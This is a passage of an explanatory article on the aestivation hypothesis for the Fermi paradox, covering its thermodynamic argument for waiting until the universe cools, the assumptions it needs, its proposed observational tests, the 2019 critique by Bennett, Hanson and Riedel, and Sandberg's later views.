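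Distance also slows it, because a message takes 326 million years to cross the sphere. As with a Jupiter brain, many separate minds could therefore run much faster than a single one. The sphere may also be too large to hold together. By a criterion quoted in the paper, it would need a mass of about 7.5 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms to resist cosmic expansion, more than twice the mass listed there for a supercluster. A smaller sphere would not be much hotter, because at a given power the temperature scales with radius as r^(−1/2).

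The paper describes three ways of using the same amount of energy, about 1.8 × 10⁶² joules. The table gives a corrected figure for one of the paper's totals and adds the duration of the coldest case.

| Temperature | Power | Duration, years | Erasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 5.7 × 10²¹ W | 10³³ | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ K | about 10¹⁰ W | 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 10⁹³ |
| about 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10⁻⁷⁵ W | about 10¹³⁰ | 10¹¹⁵ |

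For the first case, the paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures, but dividing the energy by kT ln 2 gives 10⁹⁰. Sandberg and his coauthors chose the duration of this case so that the civilization would finish before its protons decayed. Many theories predict proton decay, which would destroy all ordinary matter, but nobody has observed it. The paper uses 10³³ years here and "at least" 10³⁴ elsewhere.

The other two cases run far past either deadline. Within 10³³ years, the gain over computing at 3 K is a factor of about 400,000, the ratio of 3 K to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. Allowing 10³⁴ years raises it only to about 700,000, because the gain grows as the fourth root of the time available. The best time to wake also comes much sooner, in about 185 billion years, when the background will have cooled to 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. After that, the civilization's own heat matters more than the background.

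A further problem arises in the coldest case, at the de Sitter temperature, where thermal radiation has a typical wavelength of about 10²⁷ metres, several hundred times the width of the supercluster. A body radiates very poorly at wavelengths much longer than itself, so the black-body formula no longer applies. Krauss and Starkman had raised the same objection to Dyson's radiating creatures.

These limits also contradict the paper's claim that the mass-energy of the Earth alone, used in the cold era, could power more computing than burning the whole observable universe today. That would require a gain of about 10²⁸. Spending the Earth's mass-energy over 10³³ years means running at 17 watts, and even with a radiator the size of a supercluster, the temperature would be 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹ K, for a gain of about 5 × 10¹⁰.

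A 400,000-fold gain is still a strong reason to wait if the civilization has to send its waste heat to the background. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel disputed that premise in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019).

### Six assumptions

Even if waiting is advantageous, the aestivation hypothesis explains why we see no alien civilizations only if six assumptions hold. Some civilizations must have matured long before humanity. They must be able to expand over large volumes of space and control what is there, have solved their coordination problems, and be able to hold their territory against others. At least some of them must choose to aestivate, and aestivation must be largely invisible.

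The first two are fairly safe for the authors' purposes, because if either is false, the answer to the Fermi question is instead that nobody came early enough or that nobody can travel far. For the fifth, they rely on the size of the reward. They add that a civilization able to pause its minds would not experience the wait, so even a fairly impatient one might accept it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) notes that critics have objected to the opportunity cost of sleeping. Sandberg and his coauthors answer that a mature civilization has "seen it all" and has little more to learn from the present universe.

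The assumption that civilizations can coordinate is harder to defend. The paper treats each civilization as a "singleton", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single highest decision-maker that can settle internal conflicts. The authors argue that dangerous technologies may destroy civilizations that cannot coordinate, leaving mostly those that can. But avoiding self-destruction requires much less coordination than keeping every faction from using the civilization's energy for 185 billion years.

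The hypothesis also requires all advanced civilizations to behave alike, a weakness it shares with many answers to the Fermi question. If a million civilizations sleep and one builds visibly across thousands of galaxies, astronomers should see that one. Sandberg and his colleagues acknowledge this but argue that sleepers have a motive to prevent exceptions. A civilization that left its territory unguarded might wake to find that latecomers had used up its resources. Sleepers would therefore leave machines to stop their own members from starting early, repel invaders and prevent young civilizations from launching self-replicating probes.

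With enforcement, the hypothesis requires only that humans live inside the territory of one civilization that chose to aestivate, rather than that every civilization made the same choice. The guards also need not be large. Armstrong and Sandberg had shown that a system that slowly adds backup copies has some chance of surviving indefinitely, which partly answers Krauss and Starkman's objection that alarm clocks eventually break. At the borders, two mature civilizations would be about equally strong, and each could deter the other by threatening to destroy the resources an invader wanted. Cosmic expansion would eventually separate them anyway.

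But guards capable of policing whole galaxies could also do useful work, which makes it harder to explain why nobody sees them. In a forum post, *Hidden universal expansion*, Armstrong himself called this the main problem with the theory. He wrote that even a sleeping civilization should have automatic systems that gather intergalactic gas and keep stars from drifting out of galaxies.

Starlight is the most obvious waste. Sandberg and his co-authors point out that a star like the Sun turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. A civilization that can later convert matter fully into energy therefore loses little by letting stars burn. But the loss is large compared with the effort needed to prevent it. In the supercluster they consider, it comes to the mass of hundreds of billions of suns, and self-replicating machines could build the collectors with little effort.

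A commenter in a 2017 forum thread on the paper, also titled *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, used the same figure to argue against enforcement. If the loss of starlight is too small to matter, the sleepers have no reason to stop a neighbour from surrounding stars with collectors and computing now. They would have reason to stop a neighbour that burned matter itself, or one that seemed likely to expand and become a rival. But the hypothesis requires them to stop harmless neighbours too, because their collectors would be visible from far away.

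### What astronomers should see

Sandberg and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis by looking for places where something is suppressing the permanent loss of matter from galaxies and clusters, or for gravitationally bound structures more massive than standard cosmology predicts. Sleeping civilizations might also prevent the heaviest stars from forming, since these collapse into black holes and lock up ordinary matter. They could do this by seeding gas clouds with dust, which would make the clouds break up into smaller stars. The resulting galaxies would have unusually few bright blue stars.

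The largest projects would be easy to detect. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry every galaxy cluster out of reach of the others, so a civilization that wanted its parts to stay in contact would have to move galaxies together before then. Sandberg and his co-authors calculate that it could collect about 2,700 times the mass of its own supercluster, even after allowing for the time its machines need to reach the other galaxies. Moving the galaxies would turn a sizeable fraction of their mass into radiation, and astronomers have seen no sign of this.

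Steering galaxies away from collisions, which throw gas and stars into intergalactic space, would also be conspicuous. The authors say that changing a galaxy's velocity by the required 200 to 300 kilometres a second would use up 3.5% of its mass, even with the best possible exhaust, light itself. Their rocket equation gives about 0.1%. Even at the lower figure, if a galaxy of 10¹² solar masses made the change over a billion years, its exhaust would be about as bright as ten trillion suns.

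The correction changes one of their conclusions. Ordinary matter makes up less than 5% of such a galaxy, and most of the rest is dark matter. If steering the galaxy used 3.5% of its total mass, a civilization that could burn only ordinary matter would use up nearly all of it, so the authors concluded that a civilization that valued ordinary matter would let galaxies collide. If steering used 0.1%, the civilization would burn only a few per cent of its ordinary matter. The absence of steered galaxies is therefore evidence against these civilizations too, wherever they would lose more than that in a collision.

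The remaining possibilities are civilizations content with their own galaxy or supercluster, and civilizations that spread widely without caring whether their parts stay in touch. A civilization that wanted as many happy minds as possible could be of the second kind, since its minds need not communicate. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with Sandberg, notes that the lack of moved galaxies makes scattered local outposts more likely, and that humans might notice these only after breaking the sleepers' rules. Sandberg and Ćirković mention a related test in a Q&A on the page *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Humans could start building self-replicating probes and see whether anyone stopped them, though the two concede that this may be "rather dangerous".

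*Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) argues that the only viable answers to the Fermi question are that technological civilizations hide on purpose or have always been rare, which would rule out aestivation. Sandberg thinks the most likely reason for the silence is that aliens do not exist or are very far away. In work with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, he estimated a 53% chance that humans are alone in the Milky Way and a 30% chance that they are alone in the visible universe. If the universe is not empty, however, he finds aestivation "pretty plausible".

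## The 2019 critique by Bennett, Hanson and Riedel

The argument for sleeping depends on a joule erasing far more bits at lower temperatures. Bennett and colleagues, writing in Foundations of Physics, accept this but deny that a civilization has to use energy to erase bits. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, and that one bit of negentropy erases one bit of error whatever the background temperature. A civilization that already has negentropy therefore gains nothing by waiting to use it.

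The dispute is about where the entropy goes. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković applied the Landauer limit with the background radiation as the surroundings. Bennett and colleagues reply that entropy can go into any system whose entropy is below its maximum. That maximum depends on the system's particles, its conserved quantities and the largest volume it can fill without falling apart.

They think the assumption confuses energy with free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work in given surroundings. Almost all the energy in a charged battery is free energy, while a rock at the temperature of its surroundings contains plenty of heat but no free energy. The 2017 argument assumes that a civilization's whole store of energy is like the battery's. Such a store can do a lot of work but cannot absorb entropy, so the entropy from every erased bit has to go to the background.

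Sandberg and colleagues had already written that an ordered set of spins, or of some other conserved quantity, could be used for erasure in place of energy. But they thought a civilization would have to do work to create such a store unless it could find one "naturally untapped". Bennett, Hanson and Riedel answer that today's universe is full of untapped stores, because so many of its parts are out of equilibrium with one another.

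### A model in which waiting pays

The 2017 paper does not specify a model in enough detail to test, so Bennett and colleagues built one, with some help from its authors by e-mail. It has four parts:

- a memory tape of N bits, which starts blank and fills with random bits as the computer swaps its errors onto it;
- a reservoir that can supply a large amount of work but can absorb almost no entropy, such as a very hot system with only a few states, separated by huge energy gaps;
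- a bath, effectively infinite, whose temperature T falls on a schedule that nobody can change;
- a bit eraser, which uses work to pump entropy from the tape into the bath.

The eraser could be a box containing a single gas molecule, whose position on the left or right stands for 0 or 1. The machine swaps a bit from the tape with the molecule's position and then pushes the molecule back to the left, which releases heat. The eraser could also be an ideal refrigerator that cools the tape until nearly every bit is 0.

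The reservoir and the eraser cannot hold the tape's entropy, so it must go into the bath. By the Landauer limit, erasing N random bits takes at least NkT ln 2 of work from the reservoir. Halving T therefore doubles the number of bits that the same reservoir can erase, and a civilization that waits for the final temperature gets the full multiplier of 10³⁰. The critics accept this reasoning but object to the reservoir, which is unlike most of what a civilization would find in the real universe.

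### Two bodies and no background

Suppose instead that the civilization has two insulated bodies, each with heat capacity C, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. An ideal heat engine running between them powers the eraser, which pumps the tape's entropy into the colder body. No energy leaves the pair, so they end at the average temperature, 250 K. The hot body has lost 0.47C of entropy and the cold one has gained 0.92C. The difference is the entropy that came from the tape. For starting temperatures T₁ and T₂, the number of bits erased is

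(C/k ln 2) ln[(T₁ + T₂)²/4T₁T₂],

or about 0.64 C/k here. If each body has a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kelvin, roughly that of a kilogram of rock, this comes to 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so the result is the same today as in a trillion years.

If the two bodies had just touched, they would also have ended at 250 K with the same final entropy, but no information would have been erased. Natural processes waste negentropy this way all the time.

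### Greedy and patient strategies

Once everything the civilization controls has reached a single temperature T_R, only the difference between that temperature and the background's is left to exploit. An engine that draws a small amount of heat from the reservoir turns a fraction 1 − T/T_R of it into work, and this fraction shrinks as the reservoir cools. Adding up the work until the reservoir reaches the background temperature, and dividing by kT ln 2, Bennett and colleagues get

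N = (C/k ln 2)(β − 1 − ln β), where β = T_R/T.

They compare two ways of using this difference. A greedy civilization runs its engine immediately and again whenever the background cools a little. A patient one waits until the background reaches its final temperature and runs its engine once. The table gives the results for a reservoir at 300 K, in units of C/k ln 2. It also includes a civilization that wakes at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K, the working temperature of the 2017 paper's shortest scenario.

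| Strategy | Erasures, in units of C/k ln 2 |
|---|---|
| Greedy, first round at 3 K | 94 |
| Greedy, all later rounds | 0.35 |
| Patient, at 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 3.9 × 10⁷ |
| Patient, at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 1.1 × 10³² |

In the later greedy rounds, the civilization is assumed to act each time the background cools by 1%, which happens about 6,900 times. A round after a small drop ΔT yields about ½(ΔT/T)² units, so acting ten times as often would give ten times as many rounds but a tenth of the total yield. The greedy civilization releases nearly all its remaining heat across tiny temperature differences, where an engine can extract almost no work.

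So waiting at this stage does increase the number of bits a civilization can erase, and by a vast factor. The same formula shows why it need not sleep before then. If it leaves the bodies at 400 K and 100 K untouched until the background reaches its final temperature, each yields its own N. If it first uses the temperature difference between them to erase bits, both end up at 250 K, and each later yields the N for that temperature. This later total is smaller by exactly 0.64 C/k, the number of bits erased early. The overall total is the same because the waste heat stays in the bodies.

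However, the early share is tiny, at 0.64 C/k out of about 2.7 × 10³² C/k. A civilization can be active now without losing anything later, but almost all the erasures that its heat allows would still happen in the cold era.

### Boxes of background radiation

Bennett and colleagues argue that even a civilization whose matter has all reached one temperature need not start waiting. It can build a large insulated container around empty space, trapping the background radiation inside. The trapped radiation is a finite reservoir under the civilization's control and is colder than its matter, so an engine running between the two can power the eraser. When the radiation and the matter reach the same temperature, the civilization can build another container, and keep doing so as long as it can find more matter to build with.

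The critics' claim that this takes only a small amount of insulating matter is true only on an enormous scale. To match the heat capacity of one kilogram of rock, a container of radiation at 2.7 K would need to be a cube about 260 kilometres on a side. If the rock started at 300 K, about 28 of the table's units would be erased by the time both reached about 12 K. Even at one gram per square metre, the container's walls would have a mass of about 400,000 tonnes. Larger containers need less wall for their volume, but the walls outweigh rock of the same heat capacity as the radiation until the cube is about 670 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

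The incentive to wait therefore returns only under two conditions. The civilization must control all the matter it can reach well enough to stop every wasteful process within that matter and between it and the background. It must also have brought that matter to a common temperature, perhaps after eons of computing. From then on, the civilization can discard entropy only into the background, and every erasure takes less energy if it waits.

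### Friction and refrigeration

Bennett and colleagues object in an appendix that the 2017 paper treats error correction as the only source of entropy in computing. In the most realistic models of reversible computers, pushing a calculation forward at a finite speed also produces entropy through a kind of friction. If each step takes time τ, friction produces a/τ of entropy per step, while correcting errors that arrive at a constant rate r produces rτ. The total is lowest when τ = √(a/r), where the two amounts are equal. If negentropy is scarcer than hardware, this sets the best computing speed.

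The objection is fair as accounting, though Sandberg and colleagues did recommend running slowly to avoid extra dissipation, and noted that time is abundant in the far future. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson agrees that aliens might want to run slowly but argues that they should then start as soon as possible rather than wait. He adds that they would have to stay fairly active anyway, to watch for and respond to attacks.

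The critics also reject the 2017 paper's statement that cooling is "itself dissipative". Cooling requires negentropy but need not destroy it. A battery can power an ideal heat pump between two bodies at the same temperature, making one colder and the other hotter. Running the pump backwards recharges the battery. A civilization could therefore refrigerate its computers now to reduce errors. Halving the temperature squares the probability of a thermal error, turning one in 10³⁰ into one in 10⁶⁰. Refrigeration does not reduce the energy needed to send entropy to the open background, which still depends on the background's temperature, so the 2017 argument against it holds on that point. But because refrigeration can reduce errors now, the need for a low error rate is not a reason to wait.

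### Where the critics' own model is uncertain

Bennett and colleagues model a heat bath whose temperature falls, but they leave out every other feature of an expanding universe, including its growing volume and the falling pressure and density of its radiation. They warn that only a finite number of modes of the background radiation may be accessible from a finite region. The bath would then be finite, which might undermine both the original argument and their rebuttal.

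They mention other difficulties with the far future, including the finite size of atoms and how slowly anything exchanges heat with such thin radiation. Photons might also have a small mass. A mass of around 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts would matter at the temperatures required for the full multiplier, and experiments have ruled out only masses above about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts. They leave open whether waiting would still be worthwhile in a more realistic model, even after a civilization has used up everything else.

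Their argument depends on insulation, whose limits they also mention. Computing early sacrifices no later computation only if the civilization keeps its waste heat. If heat released at 250 K escapes, each early erasure uses energy that could have powered about 10³² erasures at the final temperature, and the argument for sleeping applies in full again. A body with Earth's mass and surface area, a heat capacity of 1,000 joules per kilogram per kelvin and a temperature of 250 K would radiate away its heat in about 400,000 years at its initial rate. To keep just over half of that heat for the 185 billion years until the 2017 paper's shortest scenario could begin, insulation would have to cut the loss about a millionfold. A sleeping civilization that stores its energy as cold, unburned matter avoids this problem.

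A civilization could store its waste heat at a lower temperature, where it leaks far more slowly, but ordinary solids hold very little heat near absolute zero. The critics have shown that thermodynamics does not require a civilization to wait. Neither side has worked out the engineering question of whether a very active civilization could keep nearly all its heat.

### Silence today and computing at the end

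The critique leaves the hypothesis much weaker as an answer to the Fermi question. The hypothesis needs early activity to be so wasteful that a patient civilization would avoid it, and Bennett and colleagues show that at least some early activity wastes nothing. They also argue that the cooling of the background gives a civilization an extra reason to expand, because even matter and radiation that are useless now become valuable once their surroundings are colder. Their first condition for sleeping also fails in the observed universe, because every shining star is a wasteful process that a civilization in full control would have stopped or put to use.

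The critics suggest, not entirely seriously, that a civilization could store matter out of sight as dark matter. Dark matter makes up most of the universe's mass and produces very little entropy, so a civilization able to make it might store matter in that form and convert it back when needed.

A cold final era is still valuable for heat that a civilization has managed to keep. There, the patient strategy beats the greedy one by the same enormous factors as before, subject to the limits on the bath. The critics note that this advantage would apply equally to a civilization that wanted to rearrange matter on a galactic scale as art, with friction taking the place of computing errors. This part of the argument is closer to the origin of the idea, which Sandberg and colleagues wrote came from asking what the best possible outcome for a civilization would be, rather than from an urge to answer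 the Fermi question.

### Sandberg's side

Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that their summary of the 2017 argument was fair, but that did not mean he agreed the argument was wrong. The critics caution that the help Sandberg and his two co-authors gave with the model does not amount to an endorsement. None of the three appears to have published a reply since.

In *What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (2021), Sandberg and Manheim touch on the physics but do not address the dispute or cite either the aestivation paper or the comment on it. They mention the "negentropy cost" of erasing data and conclude that nobody who corrects errors can survive forever on a finite amount of "energy or negentropy" at a finite temperature. That wording is compatible with the critique, but reading it as a concession would go too far.

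In Clearer Thinking's *Physical limits and the long-term future* (2024), Sandberg said that a computer can clear a bit without using energy by swapping it for a blank one, as long as it has blank memory left. This swap is a small-scale version of the critics' one-for-one exchange of bits.

Sandberg has also been writing a book, *Grand Futures*, about what physics would allow a mature civilization to do. It was an unpublished draft of 1,400 pages when he discussed it with 80,000 Hours some years after the critique. He listed how much energy a civilization can use and how much entropy it can use as separate topics. He also still imagined someone arranging to be woken in a billion or a trillion years, when the universe was more to their liking. But he said he was "rather fond" of one of Hanson's explanations for the silence, known as "grabby aliens", which does not require anyone to be asleep.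 It holds that expanding civilizations prevent new ones from arising in the regions they fill, so a young species like ours finds itself in a region that none of them has reached yet.
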